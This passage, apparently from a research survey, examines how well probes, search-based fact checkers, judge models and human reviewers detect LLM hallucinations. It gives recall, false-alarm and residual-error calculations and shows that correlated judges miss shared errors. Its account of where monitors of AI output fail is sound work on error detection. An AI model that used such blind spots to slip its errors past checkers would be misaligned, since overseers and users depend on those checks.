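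These scores are not comparable with those of Obeso and colleagues, because Lee and colleagues gave the models prepared pairs of factual and hallucinated responses instead of having them write their own. They then read the activations at the last token. A monitor in a live product has to catch errors that the model itself gave a high enough probability to write, which is probably harder. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to the paired setting.

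Linear probes may not be the best choice for free-form text either. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that non-linear probes detected invented details better than linear ones. Lee and colleagues attribute a similar finding to the difference in test design.

### Whether probes work on new subjects

A probe that has learned the peculiarities of one data set may fail on another. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues, which found that detectors based on activations do not work on new data sets without retraining. Lee and colleagues' own analysis suggests that this is because the direction that separates factual from hallucinated texts can differ between data sets. The directions for two data sets were at right angles, so a probe that used only the first would not measure the second.

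Linear probes can do worse than chance on kinds of text they weren't trained on. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of text they were trained on. But a probe trained on one form of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it usually scored true statements as more deceptive than false ones. Probes trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not transfer to those statements either.

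Broader training seems to fix the problem. A single probe trained on all the kinds of text together did well on all of them. Probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statement also transferred well to the other four, so the worst failures were in transfer between factual errors and deception. A monitor for factual errors may not need to cover deception.

Obeso and colleagues found similar results. Their probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, even though their training data included no HealthBench questions. On mathematics problems, which contain no names or dates to check, the linear probe still had an AUROC of about 0.85 for both models. However, probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. An operator who wants to monitor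 long answers should therefore label long answers for training, even though short ones take much less work to check.

### Confident errors

Simhi and colleagues looked for errors that no measure of uncertainty would catch. They selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then put harmless text before each question and kept the cases where the model answered wrongly. In one version, the added text sounded like a child asking for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, were preparing for a test.

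The researchers tested versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

These errors recurred across the two added texts more often than expected by chance. For Llama on TriviaQA, 27% of the confident errors found with either text occurred with both, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

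The Alice and Bob text may have invited mistakes, since it describes Bob, who answers, as the weaker student and says he only needs to pass. A model could be imitating a student who gets things wrong. The child's request has no such hint, but it also produced confident errors. The 10% to 40% figure applies only to questions the model could otherwise answer, so it is not a share of all errors. The study also left out cases in which a model has learned something false, and those errors would probably look certain too.

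Yeom and colleagues found a related pattern in nine models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of wrong answers, the model gave at least 20% probability to a token that could begin the right answer, and the share rose with model size. In about 80% of these cases, the model wrote a suitable first token and then went wrong, as when it answered "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" does not show that the model knew the surname, so the paper's subtitle, which says that the models fail "Despite Knowing the Answer", goes further than the evidence. The clearer cases, in which the model gave a suitable first token high probability but wrote a different one, made up 3% to 10% of all errors.

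Probes partly address confident errors because they do not depend on the model's output probabilities. The final version of Simhi and colleagues' paper adds a probe-based method, which they report dealt with these errors better than existing methods. *HACK* (2025) reports that probes trained on such errors under one kind of added text also detected them under another. The probes worked less well when the training data was not specific to the model, perhaps because an error counts as "despite knowledge" only if that model knows the answer.

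### Flaws in how researchers test detectors

To measure a detector, researchers first need to know which answers are wrong. Many have used ROUGE-L, a crude method that scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with the reference answer. Researchers often count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris" and a model replies "The capital of France is the city of Paris", only one of the reply's nine words matches, so this correct answer scores 0.2 and is counted as a hallucination.

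This favours detectors that respond to length, because long correct answers tend to fail the word-overlap test. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) compared ROUGE-L and a judge model, GPT-4o mini, with human verdicts on 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. People judged only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 74% of those marked by the judge model. The researchers then used both methods to grade the same detectors. The table gives average AUROCs over three sets of questions, without example answers in the prompt.

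| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, word overlap | Llama, judge model | Mistral 7B, word overlap | Mistral, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Eigenscore, which compares the activations behind several sampled answers, was the best of these three detectors when answers were graded by word overlap. Semantic entropy was better for both models when the judge graded the answers. A researcher who chose a detector by its published scores could therefore have picked the wrong one.

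Janiak and colleagues report a largest fall of 45.9%, for perplexity on Mistral with one set of questions. The score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is a drop of 31%. They got 45.9% by dividing by the lower figure. But a score of 0.5 is chance, so perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, and the problem is at least as serious as they suggest.

They also found that simple measures of answer length often matched or beat elaborate detectors such as semantic entropy. But length does not explain every good result. In Lee and colleagues' paired texts, length alone had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61, far below the 0.95 for their probes.

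The stricter grading has faults too. In the human check, a quarter of the answers the judge had marked wrong were right, although the check deliberately included difficult cases. Janiak and colleagues also counted refusals as hallucinations, so detectors get credit for just recognising a refusal.

### Small and large models

In Obeso and colleagues' tests on short answers, recall for token entropy fell from 86% with the 8B Llama model to 55% with the 70B model, and recall for semantic entropy fell from 75% to 55%. Recall for the linear probe rose from 76% to 86%.

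Greater confidence in wrong answers would explain the fall. Among the clearer cases that Yeom and colleagues studied, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.31 to 0.57 between the smallest and largest Qwen models, and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. It stayed at about 0.30 in base models of the same sizes, so the increase seems to come from instruction training, which affects larger models more. Simhi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. About 20% of the original Mistral model's errors had a certainty of at least 0.5, and after instruction training about 20% had a certainty of at least 0.9. Gemma 27B's errors had about the same certainty as the 9B version's, or slightly higher.

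Chakrabarti also measured lower semantic entropy in larger models. On the unsupported claims that began a run, it was 0.37 for the 0.6B model and 0.26 for the 8B model.

On long answers, model size made less difference. Token entropy did poorly for both Llama models, and the probes were somewhat better on the larger one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, especially since they come from different releases. All the probe results described here come from models with at most 72 billion parameters. It is uncertain how well probes would work on the largest frontier models, whose remaining errors may be harder to detect.

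### Who can use which signal

| Signal | What it needs | Extra cost per answer | Available to buyers of a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token | Almost none | Only if the provider returns them |
| Stated confidence | A request for a number | Small | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | About ten answers and a way to group them | About ten times the generation | Yes |
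| Probe on the answering model | Activations and labelled answers | Almost none | No |
| Probe on a second model | An open-weight model and labelled answers | One pass of the text through the second model | Yes |

Probes require access to a model's activations, which anyone running an open-weight model can see but only the developer of a closed model can. A hospital running Llama on its own computers could therefore use a stronger signal of errors than a hospital that buys access to a more capable closed model.

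It could also reuse the labelled answers that Obeso and colleagues published. Their probe for Mistral Small 24B did about as well when they trained it on Llama 8B's answers as on Mistral's own. If it chose a LoRA probe, it would have to make sure the adapters did not harm the model's answers. Obeso and colleagues found that penalising changes to the output during training preserved Llama 8B's general performance, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.89.

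Buyers of closed models can get some of the benefit by passing each finished answer through an open-weight model with a probe attached. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe on one model to check another model's answers, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the figure for the model's own answers. But every probe did worse on answers from larger models than on those from smaller ones, probably because the checking model lacked the knowledge to recognise what was true. Using an 8B model to check a frontier model is an extreme case of this problem.

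*Grounding Probes* (2026) tested this arrangement on text from six models, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT. A single probe on a separate model, combined with an existing detector, scored 0.86 to 0.93 across the six. The errors were conflicts with a supplied document, which the separate model can find by reading the document. When answers come from memory, the separate model can check them only against its own knowledge, unless the monitor also searches for evidence.

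## Checking answers against outside sources

A monitor that searches for evidence can catch errors even when the model is certain. If a model gives the same wrong date every time, the monitor can still find a web page with the right one. The monitor needs only the text of the answer, so it also works with closed models, and it can show users the page it relied on. In a 2026 test on research reports, the best search-based checker caught about 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 8% of supported ones. Some older checkers in the same test wrongly flagged more than half of the supported claims.

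### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Glover Teixeira is a Brazilian mixed martial artist. He became an American citizen in November 2023 and has donated to several charities." The wrong date is one that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found in a biography by Perplexity, an AI search engine. A typical checker handles the answer in five steps:

1. It splits the answer into three claims, about Teixeira's profession, his citizenship and his donations.
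2. It makes each claim self-contained by replacing "he" with "Glover Teixeira".
3. It searches the web or a database for each claim.
4. It compares each claim with the evidence. Wikipedia supports the first claim but contradicts the second, because it gives November 2020 as the date. Suppose the search finds nothing about donations.
5. It passes the first claim, corrects or flags the date, and passes, flags or removes the claim about charities.

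Splitting an answer into claims can lose or distort some of them and produce trivial ones. One older method turned a sentence about a Napoleonic museum into several overlapping claims, including "Longwood House is a place". Current models rarely distort or lose claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses and found that 409 matched the original text and that the model had missed only three claims. Thirteen claims were not self-contained. Searching for a claim such as "he became an American citizen" would be useless because it doesn't name the person.

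Methods also differ in how finely they split a response into facts. *VeriFact* (2025) reports an average of 24.2 facts per response for FActScore's method and 32.3 for its own. Two errors in a response would give an error rate of about 8% with the first method and 6% with the second.

In the later steps, the search may return an outdated page, or one about a different person with the same name, and the model may misread a good page. A checker that corrects answers automatically could then replace a true date with a false one.

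As with probes, false alarms add up over a long answer. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of true claims would flag at least one claim in about 40% of fully correct ten-claim answers, if its mistakes were independent. Splitting an answer into more claims makes false alarms more likely. It also adds work, because, as *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) points out, each extra claim needs its own search and comparison.

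### FActScore, SAFE and their successors

FActScore introduced the "atomic fact", a short statement with one piece of information. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on a sentence would often be partly wrong. They paid people about $4 per biography to check biographies against Wikipedia, then automated the work with software that retrieves Wikipedia passages and prompts a language model to judge whether each fact is true.

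The best version for each answering model came within two percentage points of the human score. But wrong verdicts in opposite directions can cancel out, so a method can measure a model's error rate well and still be a poor monitor. For two of the three models tested, even random labels came within nine points of the human score.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of 2024, checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. It rewrites each claim to be self-contained, discards those it labels irrelevant, and has a model write five search queries, one after another, for each remaining claim. The model then labels the claim as supported or not supported by the search results.

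Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) proposed VeriScore, a checker that extracts only claims that a search could confirm or refute. An earlier checker, SAFE, also extracted opinions and statements such as "3.2 is a number". Human raters preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's 93% of the time.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BAFE, which checks each fact against Wikipedia and runs one Google search if Wikipedia does not support it. Three people with full internet access checked 786 facts from biographies, and the researchers compared each checker with their majority verdict.

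| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore often rejected true facts because it checked only the subject's own Wikipedia page. For example, the director of *The Devil's Advocate* is listed on the film's page but not on the page about the actor Lanny Flaherty. SAFE's five searches per fact often returned duplicates or distracting material, which may be why a single search did better.

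Running searches in parallel would shorten these times, but even a faster checker can be too slow for a live chatbot. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), VeriScore makes about 60 calls to models and search engines and takes about 100 seconds to check a 14-sentence response. VeriFastScore trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass after a search has gathered the evidence.

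### Recall and false alarms on research reports

A checker's rate of agreement with people does not show how many of its mistakes are missed errors and how many are false alarms. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) includes enough figures to calculate both. The study tested checkers on 621 claims from reports that AI research tools had written after searching the web. The claims included 120 planted errors, and 27% of the other claims were also unsupported.

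The published scores imply that about 61% of the claims were supported. The recall figures below use that share, so they could be off by a percentage point or two. All the checkers except the last ran on GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Recall (unsupported claims flagged) | False alarm rate (supported claims flagged) | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | ≈80% | 59% | Negligible |
| VeriScore | ≈77% | 63% | Negligible |
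| FIRE | ≈59% | 42% | Negligible |
| GPT Researcher | ≈22% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | ≈77% | 12% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | ≈56% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | ≈80% | 8% | Not reported |

SAFE's recall is high mainly because it flags most claims, right or wrong. It uses only the short extracts that a search engine displays, and it tends to label a claim unsupported when they do not contain the answer. GPT Researcher, a general research tool, accepts claims too readily because it treats a page on the same topic as proof. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, retrieves whole documents, summarises them and then uses specific questions to check the details in the claim.

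When the monitor checked ten claims at a time, it missed 44% of unsupported claims, up from about 23%. Huang and colleagues call the loss minor because accuracy fell only from 83% to 76%, but missed errors account for nearly all of that drop. An operator who looked only at accuracy could give up much of the monitor's value to save money.

The labels may also favour DeepFact-Eval. Experts revised them over three rounds after reading an automated checker's arguments, and DeepFact-Eval supplied the arguments in two of those rounds. On two older data sets, its verdicts matched the existing labels 85% and 82% of the time. After a review of the disagreements, Huang and colleagues put its accuracy at 95% and 93%.

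### When the search finds nothing

Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from model responses with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague to check, such as one about an unnamed systematic review. For others, the results mentioned parts of the claim but not the connection between them.

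Contradictions are rare partly because people seldom deny things that nobody has claimed. Nobody is likely to have written that Teixeira has never donated to charity, so if the chatbot invented the donations, the search would probably find nothing.

Answers about obscure facts are the hardest to check, because a fact that appears rarely in training text is likely to be hard to find on the web too. Models also get these facts wrong most often. Min and colleagues found that the share of supported facts in ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the least mentioned.

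In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers. 900 are about well-known subjects, and 2% of those are wrong. The other 100 are about obscure subjects, and 40% of those are wrong. The search finds good evidence for 95% of the first group and 30% of the second, and the checker never misreads it.

| Outcome | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence contradicts the answer | 29 | 0 |
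| No evidence found | 29 | 86 |
| Evidence supports the answer | 0 | 856 |

A monitor that blocks only contradicted answers catches half of the errors without blocking any correct answers. If it also blocks answers for which it finds no evidence, it catches every error but blocks 86 correct answers, including 42 of the 60 about obscure subjects. Of the answers without evidence, 25% are wrong, compared with 6% of all answers, so a failed search is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that an answer is wrong.

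Marking these answers as unverified is therefore often better than deleting them. In *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), raters compared filtered and unfiltered answers and preferred the ones with more content. The paper suggests either loosening the filter or showing the removed claims with a flag.

In their main results, Song and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both group contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported", so an unsupported claim may be true. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) keeps "Wrong" and "Unknown" separate, but it counts a statement that mixes accurate and inaccurate content as wrong.

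Treating a failed search as proof of an error can cause many false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models could tell genuine references from false ones, which included invented papers and real papers with altered details.

| Checker | False references detected | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 97% | 48% |
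| Rule-based checker, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99% | 4% |

With database access, GPT-5.1 tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match. The two-stage system avoided this by sending only unclear cases to the language model. Kim and colleagues developed the rule-based checker alongside the test, so they treat the system's result as an upper bound.

Even that system would produce mostly false alarms if false references were rare. With ten false references in 1,000, it would flag all ten and about 37 genuine ones, so a person would still have to review every flag.

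### When the evidence misleads

A checker can approve a false claim because its source is wrong or outdated. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that said a film had brought its director "various" awards, although a table in the same article listed only one, and Perplexity had repeated the mistake. Full Fact found chatbots presenting old rules as current, and a checker that relied on an outdated page with those rules would approve the answer.

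Comparing several sources helps only if the checker can weigh them when they conflict. *FactReasoner* (2025) does this by modelling the logical relations between claims and retrieved passages, then calculating how likely each claim is to be true.

A citation in the answer does not reliably show that a claim is correct either. In FActScore's human check, 36.0% of Perplexity's supported sentences had citations, as did 37.6% of the unsupported ones. On HalluHard, real sources often did not support the claims they were cited for. Fan and colleagues point out that an ambiguous search extract can seem to confirm a false claim, so short extracts will not reliably expose such errors.

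A checker's verdicts can be very reliable when it has clear evidence. In *FineVerify* (2026), human reviewers agreed with 96.6% of GPT-5-mini's judgements and 95.9% of Gemini 3 Flash's on whether retrieved evidence supported a statement, contradicted it or did not settle it. The reviewers used the evidence the models had already found, so these figures do not measure how often the search missed a better source. Results can be much worse on harder material. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites an evaluation in which judge models scored below 55% and were weakest at verifying evidence.

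Thorough reading is expensive. At $1.16 per claim, DeepFact-Eval would cost about $23 to check an answer with 20 claims, several times what Min and colleagues paid people to check a biography in 2023. Research reports are harder to check than biographies, but few companies would spend that much on a routine chatbot answer.

### Judge models without search

A judge model without search is much cheaper, but it can compare an answer only with its own knowledge. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge the facts in biographies it had written. People had found about 42% of the facts unsupported, but ChatGPT flagged only about 10%, so it can't have caught more than about a quarter of the errors. When given Wikipedia passages, it flagged 35%, so it could have caught up to about 84% of the errors.

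A judge is more useful if it knows things the answering model does not. In the test of references, Claude Opus 4.7 detected 91% of the false ones from memory, with a 15% false alarm rate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 48%, with a 5% rate. But a judge without search can easily mistake a new or obscure fact for an invented one. By default, most of the models wrongly flagged many genuine papers published after their training data ended.

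Some errors are visible without outside knowledge. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) collected ChatGPT's explanations for 12 wrong answers, and three of them contradicted the answer. One explanation put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A judge could catch this even if it knew no more than the answering model.

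The prompt also affects accuracy. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o correctly chose the more factual of two long answers 63% of the time with one prompt and 78% with another, both times without tools.

Asking several models can remove errors that the models do not share. *Calibration Is Not Verification* uses a filter that keeps claims on which models agree and takes about 21 seconds per answer. People compared 198 of the claims it kept with Wikipedia and found that 164 were supported and 11 were false. The other 23 lacked enough evidence for a verdict.

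### People as monitors

Companies often leave the final check to the user. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* tested how well this works in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers each, and before each answer they saw a response from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong. Each response came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but had to agree not to do their own searches.

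| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Sources | 32% | 27% |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people shown sources without explanations still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so users should do better on subjects they know.

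Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link. When people did open one, they rejected 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% when they did not. Part of this difference may be because more careful people are more likely to click. People also rejected 30% of wrong answers whose explanations contained contradictions, compared with 17% of those with consistent explanations.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who used a model to judge answers were more accurate than the model alone. One group was 69% accurate, significantly worse than the model. People who also saw arguments for both possible answers were better at recognising when the model's guess was wrong.

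Experts miss many errors too. Huang and colleagues recruited specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims in reports on their own subjects. Although the specialists knew that the task included hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, they judged only 60.8% of 143 test claims correctly. Marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims contained planted errors. The specialists therefore caught between 53% and 73% of the errors.

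The specialists did much better when an automated checker challenged their verdicts and gave its evidence. Their accuracy rose to 80% after the first round and 91% after the third, as the checkers improved. No group repeated the task without a checker, so some of the gain may have come from looking at the same claims again.

In the first round, the human specialists accepted the checker's correction 80% of the time when they were wrong and the checker was right. When they were right and the checker was wrong, they gave up the right answer 17% of the time. Both were wrong on 11% of the claims, and the specialists corrected none of those.

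## What a monitor leaves behind

The better probes and search-based checkers catch about 70% to 80% of errors. How often users still see a wrong answer depends on that detection rate, the monitor's false alarm rate and the model's error rate before monitoring.

### The residual error rate

The residual error rate is the share of wrong answers among those that reach the user after monitoring. Suppose a model gets a share h of its answers wrong, and a monitor with recall r and false alarm rate f withholds every answer it flags. Wrong answers that get through make up h(1 − r) of all answers, and right answers that get through make up (1 − h)(1 − f). This gives:

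residual error rate = h(1 − r) ÷ [h(1 − r) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

The table applies the formula to 1,000 answers, with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Model's error rate | Errors caught | Errors delivered | Right answers withheld | Residual error rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 60 | 70 | 8.7% | 23% |
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 95 | 1.2% | 70% |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 99 | 0.2% | 93% |

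An error rate of 30% is realistic for the claims in a small open model's long answers, and 5% is close to the rate OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking's claims on ChatGPT prompts. In this example, switching to the better model reduces errors more than adding the monitor does. With the monitor, 8.7% of the answers users get from the 30% model are still wrong, compared with 5% from the better model without a monitor.

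The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of wrong answers for each right one. Monitoring multiplies the odds by (1 − r) ÷ (1 − f), which is about 0.22 here, whatever the model's error rate. A lower factor means that a smaller share of the delivered answers are wrong. When Kim and colleagues tested reference checkers in *HALLMARK*, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both detected about 91% of false references. But Claude wrongly flagged 15% of genuine references and DeepSeek 70%, so their factors are 0.11 and 0.30. DeepSeek would withhold more genuine references, so the false ones it missed would make up a larger share of those delivered.

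An operator can also start with a target error rate and calculate the recall needed to reach it. To cut the error rate from 5% to 0.1% with a false alarm rate of 10%, a monitor would need a recall of about 98%.

The formula assumes that flagged answers never reach the user. A monitor that only adds a warning leaves the wrong answer on the screen, and one that rewrites answers may fail to fix them. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro detected hallucinations with about 84% accuracy, and most other models scored 50% to 70%. Nearly all of them were considerably worse at locating and correcting the false words.

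### Why most alarms become false

As the model in the table improves, the monitor catches fewer errors but raises slightly more false alarms because there are more right answers to flag by mistake. With this monitor, most flags are false once the model's error rate drops below about 11%. For at least half of the flags to be correct at an error rate of 1%, the false alarm rate would have to be at most about 0.8%.

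Kim and colleagues report that the company GPTZero found invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers (1.1%) accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, though the audit may have missed some. A monitor that caught 80% of such papers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would find 42 of the 53 and wrongly flag about 479. ICLR, another machine learning conference, ran an automated reference checker in 2026 and reported a significant false alarm rate.

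Some checkers would do much worse. If 2% of references were false, about 24 out of 25 flags from GPT-5.1 without database access would be wrong, based on its results on *HALLMARK*.

### Whether any monitor catches everything

The argument that monitoring always leaves some errors has up to four premises:

- No detector has full recall at a tolerable false alarm rate.
- The errors that remain in better models are harder to detect.
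- Several monitors used together miss the same errors.
- Real questions drift away from the data used to tune the monitor.

The premise about recall alone would show that some errors remain. The other premises affect how many remain and whether the operator knows the number.

Measurements of recall support that premise. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested how well five models detected 346 hallucinations in a pipeline where several AI agents pass work to one another. Llama 3 70B detected 51% of them, and Qwen3.5 397B, the best of the five, detected 87%, with a confidence interval that extended up to 90.5%.

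The models checked for hallucinations at the first stage of the pipeline, when the errors were still raw numbers and should have been easiest to catch. The paper projects that Qwen's detection rate would drop to 60–65% by the fourth stage, leaving 35–40% of the errors in the final report. If that is right, operators should check figures before another model turns them into prose.

A monitor can come much closer to catching every error if it has complete reference data. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested detectors on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions about scientists. Errors on these questions are hard to detect because a model can have learned all the relevant facts and still combine them wrongly. Detectors without outside evidence had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66 on the full set, where 0.5 is chance. A checker with the scientists' complete profiles reached 0.987.

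A company could check its chatbot's answers this way if the chatbot only answered questions about the company's products, because the company has all those facts in a database, but a general chatbot has no such database. The premise therefore describes the monitors that researchers have tested on open-ended questions, and does not rule out a much better monitor.

### Whether better models make subtler errors

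A larger model may make fewer errors but repeat the remaining ones more consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took a model's most likely answer to each question and sampled 15 more. They called the most likely answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning as it.

They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

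The next table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. Each test used equal numbers of wrong answers, so the differences come from the kind of error.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe combined with a second model's probe | 0.87 | 0.94 |

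Semantic entropy is bound to miss errors that never vary, but token probabilities and probes also did worse on them.

A change in the mix of errors can cancel much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of errors that vary and 30% of self-consistent ones. A small model makes 100 errors that vary and 50 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 30 and 50. The larger model reduces total errors from 150 to 80, but the number the monitor misses only falls from 45 to 38.

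| Model | Errors | Caught | Recall | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 150 | 105 | 70% | 45 |
| Large | 80 | 42 | 53% | 38 |

The larger model makes 47% fewer errors, but users see only 16% fewer. An operator who assumed that the monitor's recall would stay at 70% would expect 24 errors to get through, but 38 do.

Tan and colleagues' measurements support the premise for short questions and models of up to 72 billion parameters, but it is still conjecture for frontier models. Whether the premise holds also depends on the detector, because the probes Obeso and colleagues tested did slightly better on the larger of two Llama models. Models that can search also make other kinds of error, such as misreading a web page, and those may be easier to catch.

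### Adding a second monitor

A second monitor helps most if it catches errors that the existing one misses. If each monitor misses a share m of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss the same error with probability:

joint miss rate = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If two monitors each have a recall of 80%, each misses 20% of errors, so m is 0.2. If their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both, and the pair has a recall of 96%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the share that gets past both is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, and the pair's recall is 88%.

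A second monitor also adds false alarms. The next table assumes that the model gets 5% of answers wrong, that each monitor has a false alarm rate of 10%, and that a flag from either monitor is enough to withhold an answer. In the last row, the monitors' false alarms also have a correlation of 0.5.

| Monitors | Errors missed | Right answers withheld | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 10% | 1.2% |
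| Two, independent | 4% | 19% | 0.3% |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% | 0.7% |

Adding a monitor is still worthwhile at a correlation of 0.5, but the remaining error rate is nearly three times what it would be with independent monitors.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covers 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

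Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. An operator who replaces a weak judge with a strong one may therefore gain less than the new judge's accuracy suggests.

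A judge that relies on its own knowledge will pass a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. The share of errors it misses therefore depends on both the 60% figure and how often it would be wrong on the questions the first model got wrong. If it would get half of those questions wrong, and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of these cases, it would pass 30% of the errors. Multiple-choice tests probably also make models look more alike, because they offer only a few wrong answers.

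*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong. In some cases, they all chose the same wrong answer. Some of these questions may have faulty reference answers, which would produce the same pattern.

Correlated errors also limit larger panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

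effective judges = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

For nine judges (k = 9), the result is about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, adding more judges could never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

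All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% expected from independent judges. The average judge was wrong on 32%, so about a sixth of its errors were common to all nine. These figures may be too pessimistic for factual questions, because many items were ambiguous. Kohli deliberately included items on which human annotators disagreed, and counted the majority view as correct.

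Choosing more varied models does not seem to solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

The evidence on self-consistent errors is more encouraging. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. This is compatible with the 60% figure, which excludes every question that either model answered correctly. Reading the answer with a second model helped catch these errors because the two models made different ones, and a larger model from another family tended to help most.

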